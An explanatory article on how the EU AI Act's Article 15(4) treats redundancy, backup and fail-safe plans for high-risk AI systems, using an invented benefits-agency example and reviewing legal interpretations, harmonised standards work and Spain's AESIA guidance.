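# Redundancy, backup and fail-safe requirements for high-risk AI under the EU AI Act

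## What do redundancy, backup and fail-safe mean for a high-risk AI system?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. Its strictest design duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, and Article 15 covers those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under the fourth paragraph, on robustness, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. One way to achieve this is through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". This wording is permissive, so it is unclear how far it is binding.

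The Act does not define redundancy, backup or fail-safe, and the 68 definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page don't cover error or fault either. The closest explanation is in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75*, the technical solutions may include mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation (fail-safe plans)" when it meets certain anomalies or operates outside preset boundaries. The recital also links poor robustness to safety harms and to violations of fundamental rights, the latter for example through erroneous decisions or biased outputs. The provision therefore reaches well beyond machines that can injure someone, and even a system that only produces a score needs a plan for failure.

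### Which systems, and from when

An AI system becomes high-risk in one of two ways. The first is that it is a product EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second is that its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, credit scoring, policing and public benefits. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. Article 15 covers design, so it mainly concerns the provider, but a plan that relies on staff taking over will only work if the deployer has enough staff.

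These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, mainly because the supporting technical standards and national authorities were late. A system already on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment also exempted machinery from the Act's direct design duties. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

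An invented example will illustrate the remaining terms. An employment agency receives more applications for income support than its staff can read in a week. A model uses each application and a wages register to estimate whether the applicant qualifies and how urgent the case is, and the software sorts the queue by those estimates. Case workers make the decisions, starting from the top of the queue. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives a very similar system as an example of high-risk AI, because prioritisation influences whether and when people get their benefits. Software that only assigns files to case workers is not high-risk.

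### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out the now standard engineering vocabulary for what goes wrong in a system. A *failure* is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the actual or supposed cause of an error.

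In the employment agency, the fault might be that the model gives low scores to applicants with gaps between jobs because its training data included few people who live on a string of short contracts. The fault lies dormant until such a person applies and gets a low score, which is an error inside the system. The failure occurs when that score puts her at the back of the queue and her money arrives six weeks late. If a case worker notices the score and corrects it in time, the service does not fail. Redundancy is a way to stop an error from becoming a failure.

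Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the system's intended function as well as its written specification, because the specification may be wrong. This matters more for a learned model than for ordinary software, since nobody has written down the correct score for every application. They also treat the failure of one component as a fault in whatever depends on it. If the wages register supplies a wrong figure, the register has failed, and the sorting system has an external fault even though its own code and model work correctly.

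Machine-learning researchers call any wrong output an error, but in the older vocabulary a wrong output is a failure of the model and an error only within the larger system around it. Avižienis and colleagues use "robustness" to mean dependability in the face of external faults. Robustness in Article 15(4) also covers faults inside the system.

### Random and systematic failures

Safety engineers also sort failures by how they arise. A random failure, such as a dead disk or a burnt-out power supply, comes from wear or physical chance. Two identical disks will rarely fail in the same hour, and an operator with enough disks can estimate how often they fail. A systematic failure comes from a flaw in the design, the specification or, for a learned model, the training data. The failure recurs whenever the same conditions trigger it, and every copy of the system has the flaw.

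The agency's first two precautions are ones any IT department would take. Every night it copies its database to another site. If a disk fails, the agency can restore the applications and loses at most a day's worth. But the backup can't sort applications, so the queue stands still until the restoration is complete. The backup also copies any errors in the original data, so if the register has supplied bad wage figures for a month, the backup contains them too.

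The agency also runs a second server with the same software and model. When the first server loses power, the second takes over within seconds and applicants notice nothing. The second server doesn't help with the mistake about short contracts, because it computes the same score and puts the same woman at the back of the queue. It may not help with every crash either. If a malformed file crashes the first server and the software passes the file to the second, the second will probably crash too.

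As a general rule, Avižienis and colleagues consider identical channels (a channel is one complete path from input to output) suitable for physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. For design faults, the choice of channels depends on whether the fault is reproducible. Many of the bugs that remain in large software are what they call "elusive", meaning that a rare combination of internal state and outside requests triggers them. Going back to an earlier state and trying again often gets past such a bug, so an identical copy can be of some use against design faults of this kind. A "solid" fault, which anyone can reproduce by supplying the same input, needs separately designed channels.

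A model's wrong answers are usually of the solid kind. Once trained, a typical scoring model is a fixed set of numbers and a fixed calculation, so the same application gets the same score every time, on either server. But a language model that picks its words partly by chance may answer differently on a second run. Repeating the question can then average out some of the chance variation, though it won't remove a consistent bias. A hardware fault can also corrupt the output of a good model. These exceptions would not account for most wrong scores in a benefits office.

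Accuracy figures tend to hide this. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If a model with fixed outputs is 95% accurate, the 5% error rate is an average over the test cases, and the model is wrong about particular kinds of application each time they come in. The figure can be misread as something like a disk's failure rate, as if each applicant ran a fresh 5% risk. The woman with the short contracts will get the same wrong result however often she resubmits the same form.

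### Identical or diverse, standby or voting

Redundancy means having more than one channel that can perform a function, so that the function continues if one channel fails. Designers decide whether the channels are copies of each other or differ in design, which is called diverse redundancy. They separately decide whether the extra channel waits in reserve or works all the time.

The agency could buy a second model from another supplier, trained on different data with a different method, and keep it on standby so that sorting can continue if the agency has to withdraw the first one. But the standby model helps only if a person or system notices that the first has failed, and nothing about a low score for an applicant with short contracts would signal a failure.

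The agency could instead run both models on every application and compare the results. A fault in only one model would then show up as a disagreement. Comparing two models doesn't show which one is right, so the agency needs a rule for disagreements, such as having a case worker read the file or using the higher score. With three models, the agency can use the majority result and keep processing applications without a pause. However, Avižienis and colleagues point out that voting can conceal a gradual loss of redundancy. One of the three models may be wrong for weeks and outvoted each time, and the agency learns of it only when a second model goes wrong and the majority flips. Practical systems therefore also record and investigate disagreements.

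Adding a second or third model does not protect against the models being wrong together. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure when a single cause defeats several channels. Avižienis and colleagues use the term common-mode failure for failures that come from errors the system's checks cannot tell apart. The cause may lie outside the models, as when both take the same wrong figure from the wages register. It may also lie in the training data, if two suppliers used records of past decisions in which case workers were too strict about gaps between jobs. The models then agree on a wrong answer, and their agreement looks like confirmation. How much the agency gains from its second model depends almost entirely on how often this happens, and using two suppliers is no evidence that it is rare.

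### Stopping and carrying on

A fail-safe design aims to put the system into a safe state when something fails, rather than to keep the service going. A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain, for a stated time, without unacceptable risk. The standard example is a railway brake that clamps on when air pressure drops. The definition includes a time limit because the risk can grow the longer the system stays in that state. A train stopped on open track is safe enough for an hour, but less safe over a winter night with the heating off.

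Some systems cannot reach such a state. An aircraft's flight controls cannot stop in mid-air, so they have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a failure, which requires redundancy. Degraded operation is a middle option, in which the system delivers only part of its service. For example, the agency could switch off the model and take applications in order of arrival. It would still process applications, but urgent ones would no longer get priority.

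Avižienis and colleagues define a fail-safe system as one whose failures are all, to an acceptable extent, minor, meaning that the harm they cause is similar in size to the benefit of correct service. This definition is more useful for a system that only sorts files, because it does not assume that stopping is harmless. It is a minor failure if the agency's software halts for an afternoon, but if it halts for a month and nobody takes over, people go without income. *Recital 58* of the AI Act describes applicants for public assistance as typically dependent on it and in a vulnerable position towards the authority that pays.

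The phrase "backup or fail-safe plans" in Article 15(4) combines two kinds of plan that can conflict. A backup plan keeps the service available, while a fail-safe plan may interrupt it. Avižienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the attributes that can require a trade-off. Simply stopping the system is not redundancy, since no second means performs the function. A stop becomes part of a redundant design only when a fallback takes over from the main system. On this reading, "backup" in the Article also has to mean more than a nightly copy of a database, which is what the word suggests to most people who work with computers.

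The agency's obvious fallback is its own staff. The provider adds a runtime monitor, a component that watches the system in operation and passes an application to a case worker, without a score, when a required field is missing or the application looks unlike anything in the training data. Unlike the other three precautions, this covers unusual cases that no available model handles well, because a case worker can phone the applicant and ask. Staff can also take over if the whole system fails, but the agency bought the software because it has too few people to read all the files. A long outage would therefore cause a backlog and the late payments that the system was supposed to prevent.

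The handover also depends on the monitor, which can fail in two ways. It may raise a false alarm and send staff applications that the model would have scored correctly, leaving them less time for difficult ones. Or it may miss a wrong score. The applicant with short contracts has filled in every field, and her form resembles thousands of others, so her application would probably pass the monitor and keep its low score.

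## Does the AI Act oblige providers to build in redundancy?

The provider of the employment agency's software could leave out all of these precautions without breaching the redundancy clause in Article 15(4), because the clause permits redundancy but doesn't require it. The provider would still have to make the system as resilient as possible by other means, and for some failures only redundancy will do that. The Act therefore imposes no general duty to build in redundancy, but it can require it in effect.

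### What the words require

Under Article 15(4), as published on the European Commission's page, systems "shall be as resilient as possible", and "technical and organisational measures shall be taken" to that end. Robustness "may be achieved" through technical redundancy, so redundancy is optional. A provider must take some measures, but they need not include redundancy if they make the system resilient enough. Backup and fail-safe plans are even further from being required, since a second "may" introduces them as examples of what redundancy can include.

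Redundancy also doesn't guarantee compliance. An authority could accept the agency's second server as redundancy and still find the system too fragile, because the copy repeats the first server's wrong scores. The sentence on redundancy covers only "technical" solutions. Case workers who stand ready to read applications are an organisational measure, so they come under the sentence with "shall". The provider must take some organisational measures, but the paragraph doesn't specify this one.

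The phrase "where appropriate" appears only in Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, under which technical solutions "shall include, where appropriate," measures against attacks such as data poisoning. A provider must therefore take such a measure when it is appropriate. Lawmakers could have made redundancy a conditional duty in the same way, but did not. Recital 75 doesn't impose a duty either, because a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot add a duty to it. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the recital also mentions fail-safe mechanisms only as an example ("for instance").

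### Where the clause came from

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) traces the robustness requirement to ethics guidelines published in 2019 by an expert group that the Commission appointed. The group suggested fallback plans in which a system switches from a statistical model to hand-written rules or to a person. This is more specific than anything in Article 15 and closer to what engineers mean by a fallback.

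The Commission's proposal of April 2021 required high-risk systems to be "resilient" and already contained the redundancy sentence in its present form. The Council kept that sentence in its position of December 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament raised the standard to "as resilient as possible" and added a requirement for technical and organisational measures. It also wanted the redundancy sentence to mention input from the user where necessary. The final Act kept Parliament's stronger duty but dropped the reference to the user, which was the only hint that the organisation running the system should help plan the fallback. Redundancy was optional in all of these texts, so it is hard to argue that "may" was a drafting error.

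*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, shows that the 2026 amendment did not change the wording of Article 15(4). The amendment did change the clause's scope, and not only for machinery. A new Article 2(13) lets the European Union limit Articles 9 to 15 for AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices, where the product's own law protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. The exception does not cover CV filters or credit scorers.

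### How resilient is "as resilient as possible"?

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which sounds weaker than the "as resilient as possible" standard in Article 15(4). Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 1 as the general principle and paragraph 4 as its specification, so the appropriate level of robustness is the highest possible one. They also point out that paragraph 5 requires systems only to be "resilient" against attackers. In their view, the robustness duty is stricter because errors and faults, unlike attackers, are mostly within the provider's control.

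Taken alone, this reading sets no limit on how much redundancy a provider must add. A provider can nearly always add a third model to the first two, and if every feasible addition were compulsory, the permission in the redundancy clause would mean very little. Nolte and colleagues avoid this result by relying on Articles 8 and 9. Article 8(1) ties all the requirements to the system's intended purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", roughly what competent developers can currently do. Article 9, on risk management, adds three limits, set out on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. It covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information. The measures must strike an "appropriate balance" in meeting the Act's requirements. The remaining risk must be acceptable but need not be zero. At the agency, for example,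 a second model would give attackers another target and case workers another score to interpret, and the provider could weigh both drawbacks against the gain in resilience.

*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives cost a larger role. It interprets the Act using a test from safety regulation, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this test, the provider must keep reducing risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Teichmann treats "as far as possible", a phrase Article 15(4) uses for systems that learn from their own outputs, as another way of stating this test. The same argument would apply to "as resilient as possible".

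The text gives this reading some support, mainly through the word "reasonably" in Article 9(3). Proportionality is also a general principle of EU law, and a court is unlikely to demand unlimited spending. But Articles 8, 9 and 15 do not mention cost, and Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The EU's Medical Device Regulation similarly requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and it explains that phrase in terms of the balance of benefit and risk, without mentioning cost.

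The drafting history supports the same conclusion. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called the Commission's approach to acceptable risk unworkable and urged lawmakers to adopt amendments from Parliament that would have introduced reasonableness and cost–benefit considerations. The final Article 9(5) requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The wording therefore favours Nolte and colleagues, although no court has had the chance to rule because the duties do not apply yet.

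The two readings differ less in practice than they appear to. Teichmann also concludes that nobody should deploy a system whose risk stays unacceptable even with state-of-the-art measures, whatever the cost of improving it. The readings disagree about systems that are already acceptable but that an expensive further measure would make more resilient. On the stricter reading, the provider must take the measure if it is part of the state of the art and doesn't interfere with the other requirements. On Teichmann's reading, the provider may decline only if the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit, not just slightly above it.

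### When the option becomes a duty

In practice, a provider must build in redundancy when the risk is unacceptable without it, acceptable with it, and no other measure achieves the same result. The obligation then comes from Article 9(5) and the words "as resilient as possible"; the redundancy clause only identifies a way to meet it. The provider can still avoid building in redundancy by narrowing the system's intended purpose to exclude the dangerous cases, or by keeping the system off the market.

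Article 9(5) also restricts what counts as another measure. The provider must first reduce risk through design, then control what it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Suppose the agency's model produces a score even when the wages register is down and half the input is missing. If the software could easily detect the missing data and hold the file for a case worker, a warning in the manual would not be enough.

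Under the same test, redundancy is sometimes not required. A second copy of the agency's model would not help applicants on short contracts, so the provider does not have to install one for their sake under either reading. A differently built model might help them, but only if it is usually right about the people the first model gets wrong. Whether the Act requires one therefore depends on how often it is right about those people, which the provider may never have measured.

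What the Act requires of providers can also change as the state of the art advances, even if the law stays the same, so a fallback that is optional in 2027 could be expected by 2030. Teichmann considers an AI system that balances an electricity grid and could, under a very rare condition, still cause a power cut. A provider that ignores this condition probably falls short of the state of the art if similar systems elsewhere have dealt with it. If nobody knows how to deal with it, the provider can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable for now.

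One weakness of the test is that Article 9(5) doesn't specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable. At first, it will usually be the provider. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an outside body, as the European Union's amendment confirms. Providers of the other systems assess their own. Article 9(8) offers some protection because providers must test against metrics and probability thresholds they have set in advance. This makes it harder for them to decide that a disappointing failure rate is acceptable after seeing it.

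### Two firmer rules

Article 14, on human oversight, contains two rules that leave the provider less choice. Under the first, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system so that its overseers can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", but a provider that omits the stop function has to argue that it would be inappropriate or disproportionate, whereas one that omits a backup can point to another measure that works.

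The stop function covers only part of what a fail-safe plan would. A person has to notice the problem and press the button, while the mechanisms in Recital 75 could interrupt the system automatically. The rule also doesn't require anything to take over afterwards. The agency's software could comply even if it switched off cleanly and left several thousand applications unsorted.

The second rule comes closer to compulsory redundancy than anything else in Articles 14 and 15. It applies to remote biometric identification, meaning software that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule therefore sets the minimum number of people who must check a match and requires them to agree.

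The two-person check guards against false matches, but if the software misses someone it should have recognised, there is no match to verify. The two people also need not be very independent. Recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows them to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. They may well look at the same two photographs and make the same mistake. The rule also does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are the most obvious users of this technology, so this exception could remove much of the rule's effect.

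### Who has to do what

Most of the obligations fall on the provider. Article 16 requires it to ensure that the system meets all the design requirements, and Article 11 requires it to document how. According to Osborne Clarke's list of the Annex IV contents, this documentation includes the system's architecture, its robustness tests and the provider's decisions about "any possible tradeoff" between technical solutions. A provider that considered a second model and rejected it should therefore have a record of why. It must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to an authority that makes a reasoned request. This record may prove more useful than the redundancy clause, because an authority can ask to see the provider's reasoning even when the law doesn't require a particular solution.

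The instructions for use must state the level of robustness that the provider tested and that the deployer can expect, along with known circumstances that could lower it. They must also describe the human oversight measures and the computing resources the system needs. If the agency's fallback is a team of case workers, the instructions are the place to say so. A sensible provider would also say how many files the team might receive in an hour, though the Act doesn't require that figure.

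Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authority and suspend its use. The article does not require them to have another way of doing the work, so the agency could be legally bound to switch off its software with nobody available to sort the queue. The provider can cause the same problem, since Article 20 obliges it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act.

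Redundancy also creates legal work. If the provider buys its standby model from another company, Article 25 requires a written agreement on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A standby model that scores the same applicants must meet the same requirements as the main one. An agency that trained its own standby model and put it into service under its own name would become that model's provider, with all of a provider's duties. A fixed fallback rule, such as "take applications in order of arrival", involves much less legal work because a rule that people wrote out in full generally isn't an AI system.

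### Fines

Under Article 99, providers and deployers that breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two amounts applies, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million faces at most €600,000. The European Union's amendment extended this relief to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps. Each member state decides how far its public authorities, such as the employment agency, can face fines.

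These are maximum fines, and an authority can also respond with a warning. A provider cannot be fined merely for lacking a backup. The authority would have to show that the system was not resilient enough or that the provider left an unacceptable risk in place, either of which is much harder to prove than a missing stop button.

### Three systems

If a CV filter goes down for a day, recruiters can read the CVs themselves or extend the deadline, so the Act hardly calls for a standby model. Rejecting CVs unread is more serious. If an employer receives 10,000 CVs and the software gives a score of zero to 200 it can't parse, 200 people lose their chance because of a file format. A recruiter could read those 200 in ten hours, at three minutes each. That fallback is technically feasible and cheap, and it's difficult to see how either interpretation would excuse a provider for leaving it out. The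 case for a second model to check the other 9,800 is weaker. Teichmann mentions CV screening as a use where periodic audits and the ability to override the system might suffice, which is probably right for a well-tested filter.

The fail-safe response for a credit-scoring system is easiest to define when a data feed breaks. If the link to the credit register fails and the software treats missing debt records as no debt, some people will get loans they can't repay. The system should hold affected applications until the data returns. Banks already have firmer duties on outages under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on IT failures in finance, which requires backup and recovery arrangements.

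The two readings could produce different results for wrong refusals. Suppose a lender's scorer already has an acceptable level of risk, and adding a second scorer, with staff to review disagreements, would cost €400,000 a year. If the second scorer prevented 4,000 wrong refusals, each would cost €100 to avoid, and the lender would struggle to call that grossly disproportionate. If the two models nearly always made the same mistakes and the second prevented only 50, each would cost €8,000 to avoid, and Teichmann's test might let the lender decline to add the second scorer. Nolte and colleagues' reading would not let it decline on price alone, although it could still argue that a measure with so little effect isn't part of the state of the art.

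The case for redundancy is strongest for machinery. Suppose a camera system stops a metal press when it detects a hand inside. A missed hand means an amputation, and no provider can promise that more training data will eliminate misses. A fence would make redundancy unnecessary, but it won't work if workers have to reach in to load the press. The remaining option is a second detection method, such as a light curtain, which stops the press when something breaks a beam and uses no learned model. If the camera alone leaves an unacceptable risk and no other measure would reduce it enough, the manufacturer must add the second method or not sell the press.

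For machinery, however, the obligation will come from requirements that the Commission has yet to add to the machinery law. These must "reflect" the AI Act's design requirements and give a consistent level of protection, so the Commission could either copy the optional wording or write something stricter. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by a French occupational-risk body, concludes that the effect will depend on the precise content of those requirements. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* is more critical and attributes the change to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. The gap is smaller for redundancy than for most of the AI Act's requirements, because the machinery law already requires that a fault in a control system's hardware or logic must not create a hazardous situation. That rule is firmer than the AI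 Act's "may be achieved", but engineers wrote it with broken relays and software bugs in mind, and a camera model that overlooks a gloved hand may have no fault of that kind.

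## What do standards and official guides tell providers to build?

The Act doesn't specify which redundancy to build, so providers will look to technical standards. If a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard (a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal), authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then demonstrate compliance another way.

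As of October 2026, there was no harmonised standard on robustness. Spain's AI supervisor has published a guide in the meantime, but its advice on redundancy is mostly about keeping servers running.

### What the Commission ordered

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations that share a committee on AI, write the standards at the European Commission's request. The current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (C(2025) 3871), lists ten subjects. It has only two sentences on robustness, and the second requires the specifications to "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 15(4)".

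The request includes redundancy, so a standard that covered only testing would not satisfy it. A standard can't make redundancy compulsory where the law makes it optional, but it can describe how a provider that chooses redundancy can implement it competently. If the drafters leave something out, they must list it in an annex, and the presumption of conformity does not extend to it.

The drafters can also define terms the Act leaves undefined, provided they don't contradict the lawmakers' intent. They would help just by distinguishing a copy of a database from a second way of doing the work.

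The request also defines "state of the art", the phrase that limits how much resilience the Act can demand. It means a stage of technical capability that is based on consolidated findings and "accepted as good practice in technology", which does not necessarily include the latest experimental research. A provider can therefore expect the standard to leave out training methods that exist only in research papers. But accepted practice in much of the software industry is to replicate servers, and a standard that followed it closely might go no further. The Commission wrote this definition for the people drafting standards, though an authority could easily use it when applying the Act itself.

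One document can't anticipate every use, so the standards must at least offer a range of technical options that a provider can assess against its system's purpose. Drafters must also consider the costs to small and medium-sized firms, so cost may affect the standards even though the articles don't mention it.

### Where the robustness standard stands

In May 2025, a single planned standard covered both accuracy and robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists the draft as prEN 18229-2. It describes "high-level horizontal requirements", which apply across all sectors, and a method for adapting them to particular domains.

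The committee has since split the subjects into separate parts. By July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed transparency as Part 2 and had no part on robustness. Accuracy is now Part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Robustness became Part 5, prEN 18229-5, which DIN says started as a project on 4 August 2026. Later that month, DIN's page listed no draft. The drafters presumably have text left over from the combined part, so they may be further along than the start date suggests.

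The numbering can mislead anyone looking for the draft. DIN lists a draft of Part 2 under the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract describes requirements for transparency.

CEN and CENELEC missed both the original April 2025 deadline for the standards and the extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then, only EN 18286, the quality management standard, had reached the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers how a provider sets up and maintains its quality management system. Conforming to it does not give a provider a presumption that its AI system is resilient.

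In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the Enquiry for EN 18286, the stage at which national members vote and comment on a draft, would open within weeks. The standard therefore took roughly a year to get from Enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to enter its Enquiry around the end of 2026 to be ready by 2 December 2027, when the Annex III duties begin. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, although the Commission has already replaced it once because of delays.

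The October 2025 decision also lets a standard skip the final vote if the Enquiry result is positive, with the committee dealing with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but if the robustness standard skips the vote, its redundancy clause could be published unchanged even if a national body objects that it is too vague.

Outsiders have limited means of checking how EU standards for AI are developed. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. The EU's highest court held in 2024 that the public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards, but an unfinished draft is not yet a harmonised standard.

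Article 96 of the Act also requires the Commission to develop guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, which include the redundancy clause. These guidelines can explain what the Commission expects, but following them does not give providers a presumption of conformity.

### What Spain's guide recommends

AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, developed its advice in a pilot scheme with companies and technical experts. Its robustness guide, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), is not legally binding, and AESIA plans to update it as standards appear. The guide already needs an update because it lists prEN 18229-2 as the future standard on accuracy and robustness.

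Section 4.3 of the guide covers redundancy and backup plans. The provider should supply:

- automatic copies of data, models, algorithms and logs
- mechanisms that let these components fail safely
- tools for recovering the system after a failure
- tools for tracing where data came from and reproducing the model.

The copies should exist locally and elsewhere, for example in secure cloud hosting. AESIA also recommends geographically separate sites and capacity that grows with demand. Deployers have to know what redundancy the provider supplies, and those that install the system on their own premises have to reproduce the provider's set-up accurately.

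The guide's worked example is a system that helps police detect false crime reports. People can file a report at any station at any time, so the system must always be available. The provider spreads its storage and application servers over data centres in different places so the service continues if one site fails. A software tool tests each new version and checks its accuracy before distributing it across the infrastructure.

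This is sensible protection against a fire or a power cut. But earlier in the guide, AESIA warns that the same system's model may label a genuine report as false, and that the police may then not treat it properly. If the model does this to reports from people who write poor Spanish, the extra data centres would help no more than the employment agency's second server, and the recovery tools would restore the same faulty model. Tracing tools can help engineers find the cause, but usually only after somebody has noticed the problem. The accuracy check before release could catch it if the test set contains enough of these reports, though the problem might still not show in an average score.

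Section 4.3 does not mention a differently built model or a simple rule that could take over the assessment. The guide's English version quotes Article 15(4) with "backups" where the Act has "backup". This may be only a translation slip, but "backups" suggests copies of files, and the wording may have encouraged that reading.

Other parts of the guide do cover a model that keeps running but gives wrong outputs. AESIA wants the system to raise an alert when its robustness is compromised, and to shut down automatically if nobody responds within a time established as safe. The provider should state minimum values for its robustness measures and offer a way to notify an operator or interrupt the system when these can't be guaranteed. The guide also recommends warning systems for "silent" failures, in which the model's performance drops without any visible fault. These measures are monitors and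 fail-safe plans, whatever heading they appear under. In the police example, however, an automatic shutdown would interrupt the service that the extra data centres are there to maintain, and Section 4.3 doesn't settle what happens to the reports in the meantime.

The guide's other example, a system that evaluates employees for promotion, comes closer to redundancy against wrong outputs. Employees with incomplete records could receive unfair evaluations, so the system lists people with less information than average for staff to fill the gaps. It also produces an alternative evaluation, using the records of employees with complete data to estimate what is missing. This second evaluation addresses the error itself, but its estimates may be wrong if people with incomplete records differ from their colleagues, for example because they have just transferred from another company.

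### What functional safety adds

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with control equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe, such as the circuit that stops a press. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, includes a method for estimating how often redundant channels fail together. Three newer documents extend the field to AI.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, distinguishes between AI inside a safety function and AI that controls equipment while a conventional safety function guards it. With a conventional guard, the model can be wrong without injuring anyone as long as the guard works. For example, a light curtain stops a press when someone reaches in, whatever the camera model outputs. The document also discusses diverse redundancy, supervision functions that keep a model's behaviour within safe limits, and detectors that trigger a switch away from the model.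 As a technical report, it describes methods but sets no requirements.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned series on the same subject, is meant to set requirements. Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and builds on two existing car standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electronics and software, and requires engineers to specify a safe state and how quickly the vehicle must reach it. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a pedestrian detector overlooks a person in a wheelchair. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses both kinds of problem in machine-learning components, and requires developers to support their safety measures, including any redundancy or monitoring, with evidence in a structured safety argument.

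These documents would be more useful to a manufacturer than AESIA's section on redundancy, because they cover what happens when a working model gives a dangerous output. But none of them gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, and cars fall under separate vehicle-approval law, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. The European Commission allows harmonised standards to build on international ones only if they fit the Act's purpose, which includes protecting fundamental rights, whereas functional safety is mainly about physical harm. The employment agency could borrow the idea of a supervision function to limit how far a low score can push an application down the queue, but it would have to decide for itself how many weeks of delay are acceptable.

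### Should one standard cover every sector?

The drafts in the prEN 18229 series aim to cover all sectors. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach doesn't work for robustness, because the word has little practical meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which disturbances. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. If a generic standard doesn't specify them, providers have to make these difficult choices themselves, and some may choose the criteria that are easiest to meet.

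They compare two published studies of medical image classifiers that detect disease with the same broad type of neural network. The first study, on kidney cancer, tested its classifier against six kinds of deliberate image manipulation. The second, on tuberculosis, trained its classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested whether it still worked on American ones. Each test suits its own study, but a classifier could pass either one and fail the other. Similarly, a provider can't choose a useful second channel for redundancy until it knows which failures that channel has to survive.

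Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping a generic standard for principles and shared terms, and adding domain-specific standards that list the likely disturbances. They also propose a public repository of tests and good practices, to which providers could contribute their own experience. This would make the advice easier to update, though the contributions would only be informative. In support, they cite the Commission's original 2023 request, which they read as calling for sector-specific detail where relevant. The 2025 version says that standards "may" include such detail, and only the range of technical options is compulsory.

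*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), argues for generic standards. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the JRC wants a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, with sector-specific additions only where strictly necessary. It also wants the common requirements to be prescriptive and clear enough to use in practice. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible, but they accept that generic standards are more efficient to develop and maintain. That advantage is considerable here because the request covers ten subjects and Annex III lists eight areas of use, so a separate standard for each combination would mean 80 documents. By October 2026, the organisations responsible for writing the standards had got one into the Official Journal.

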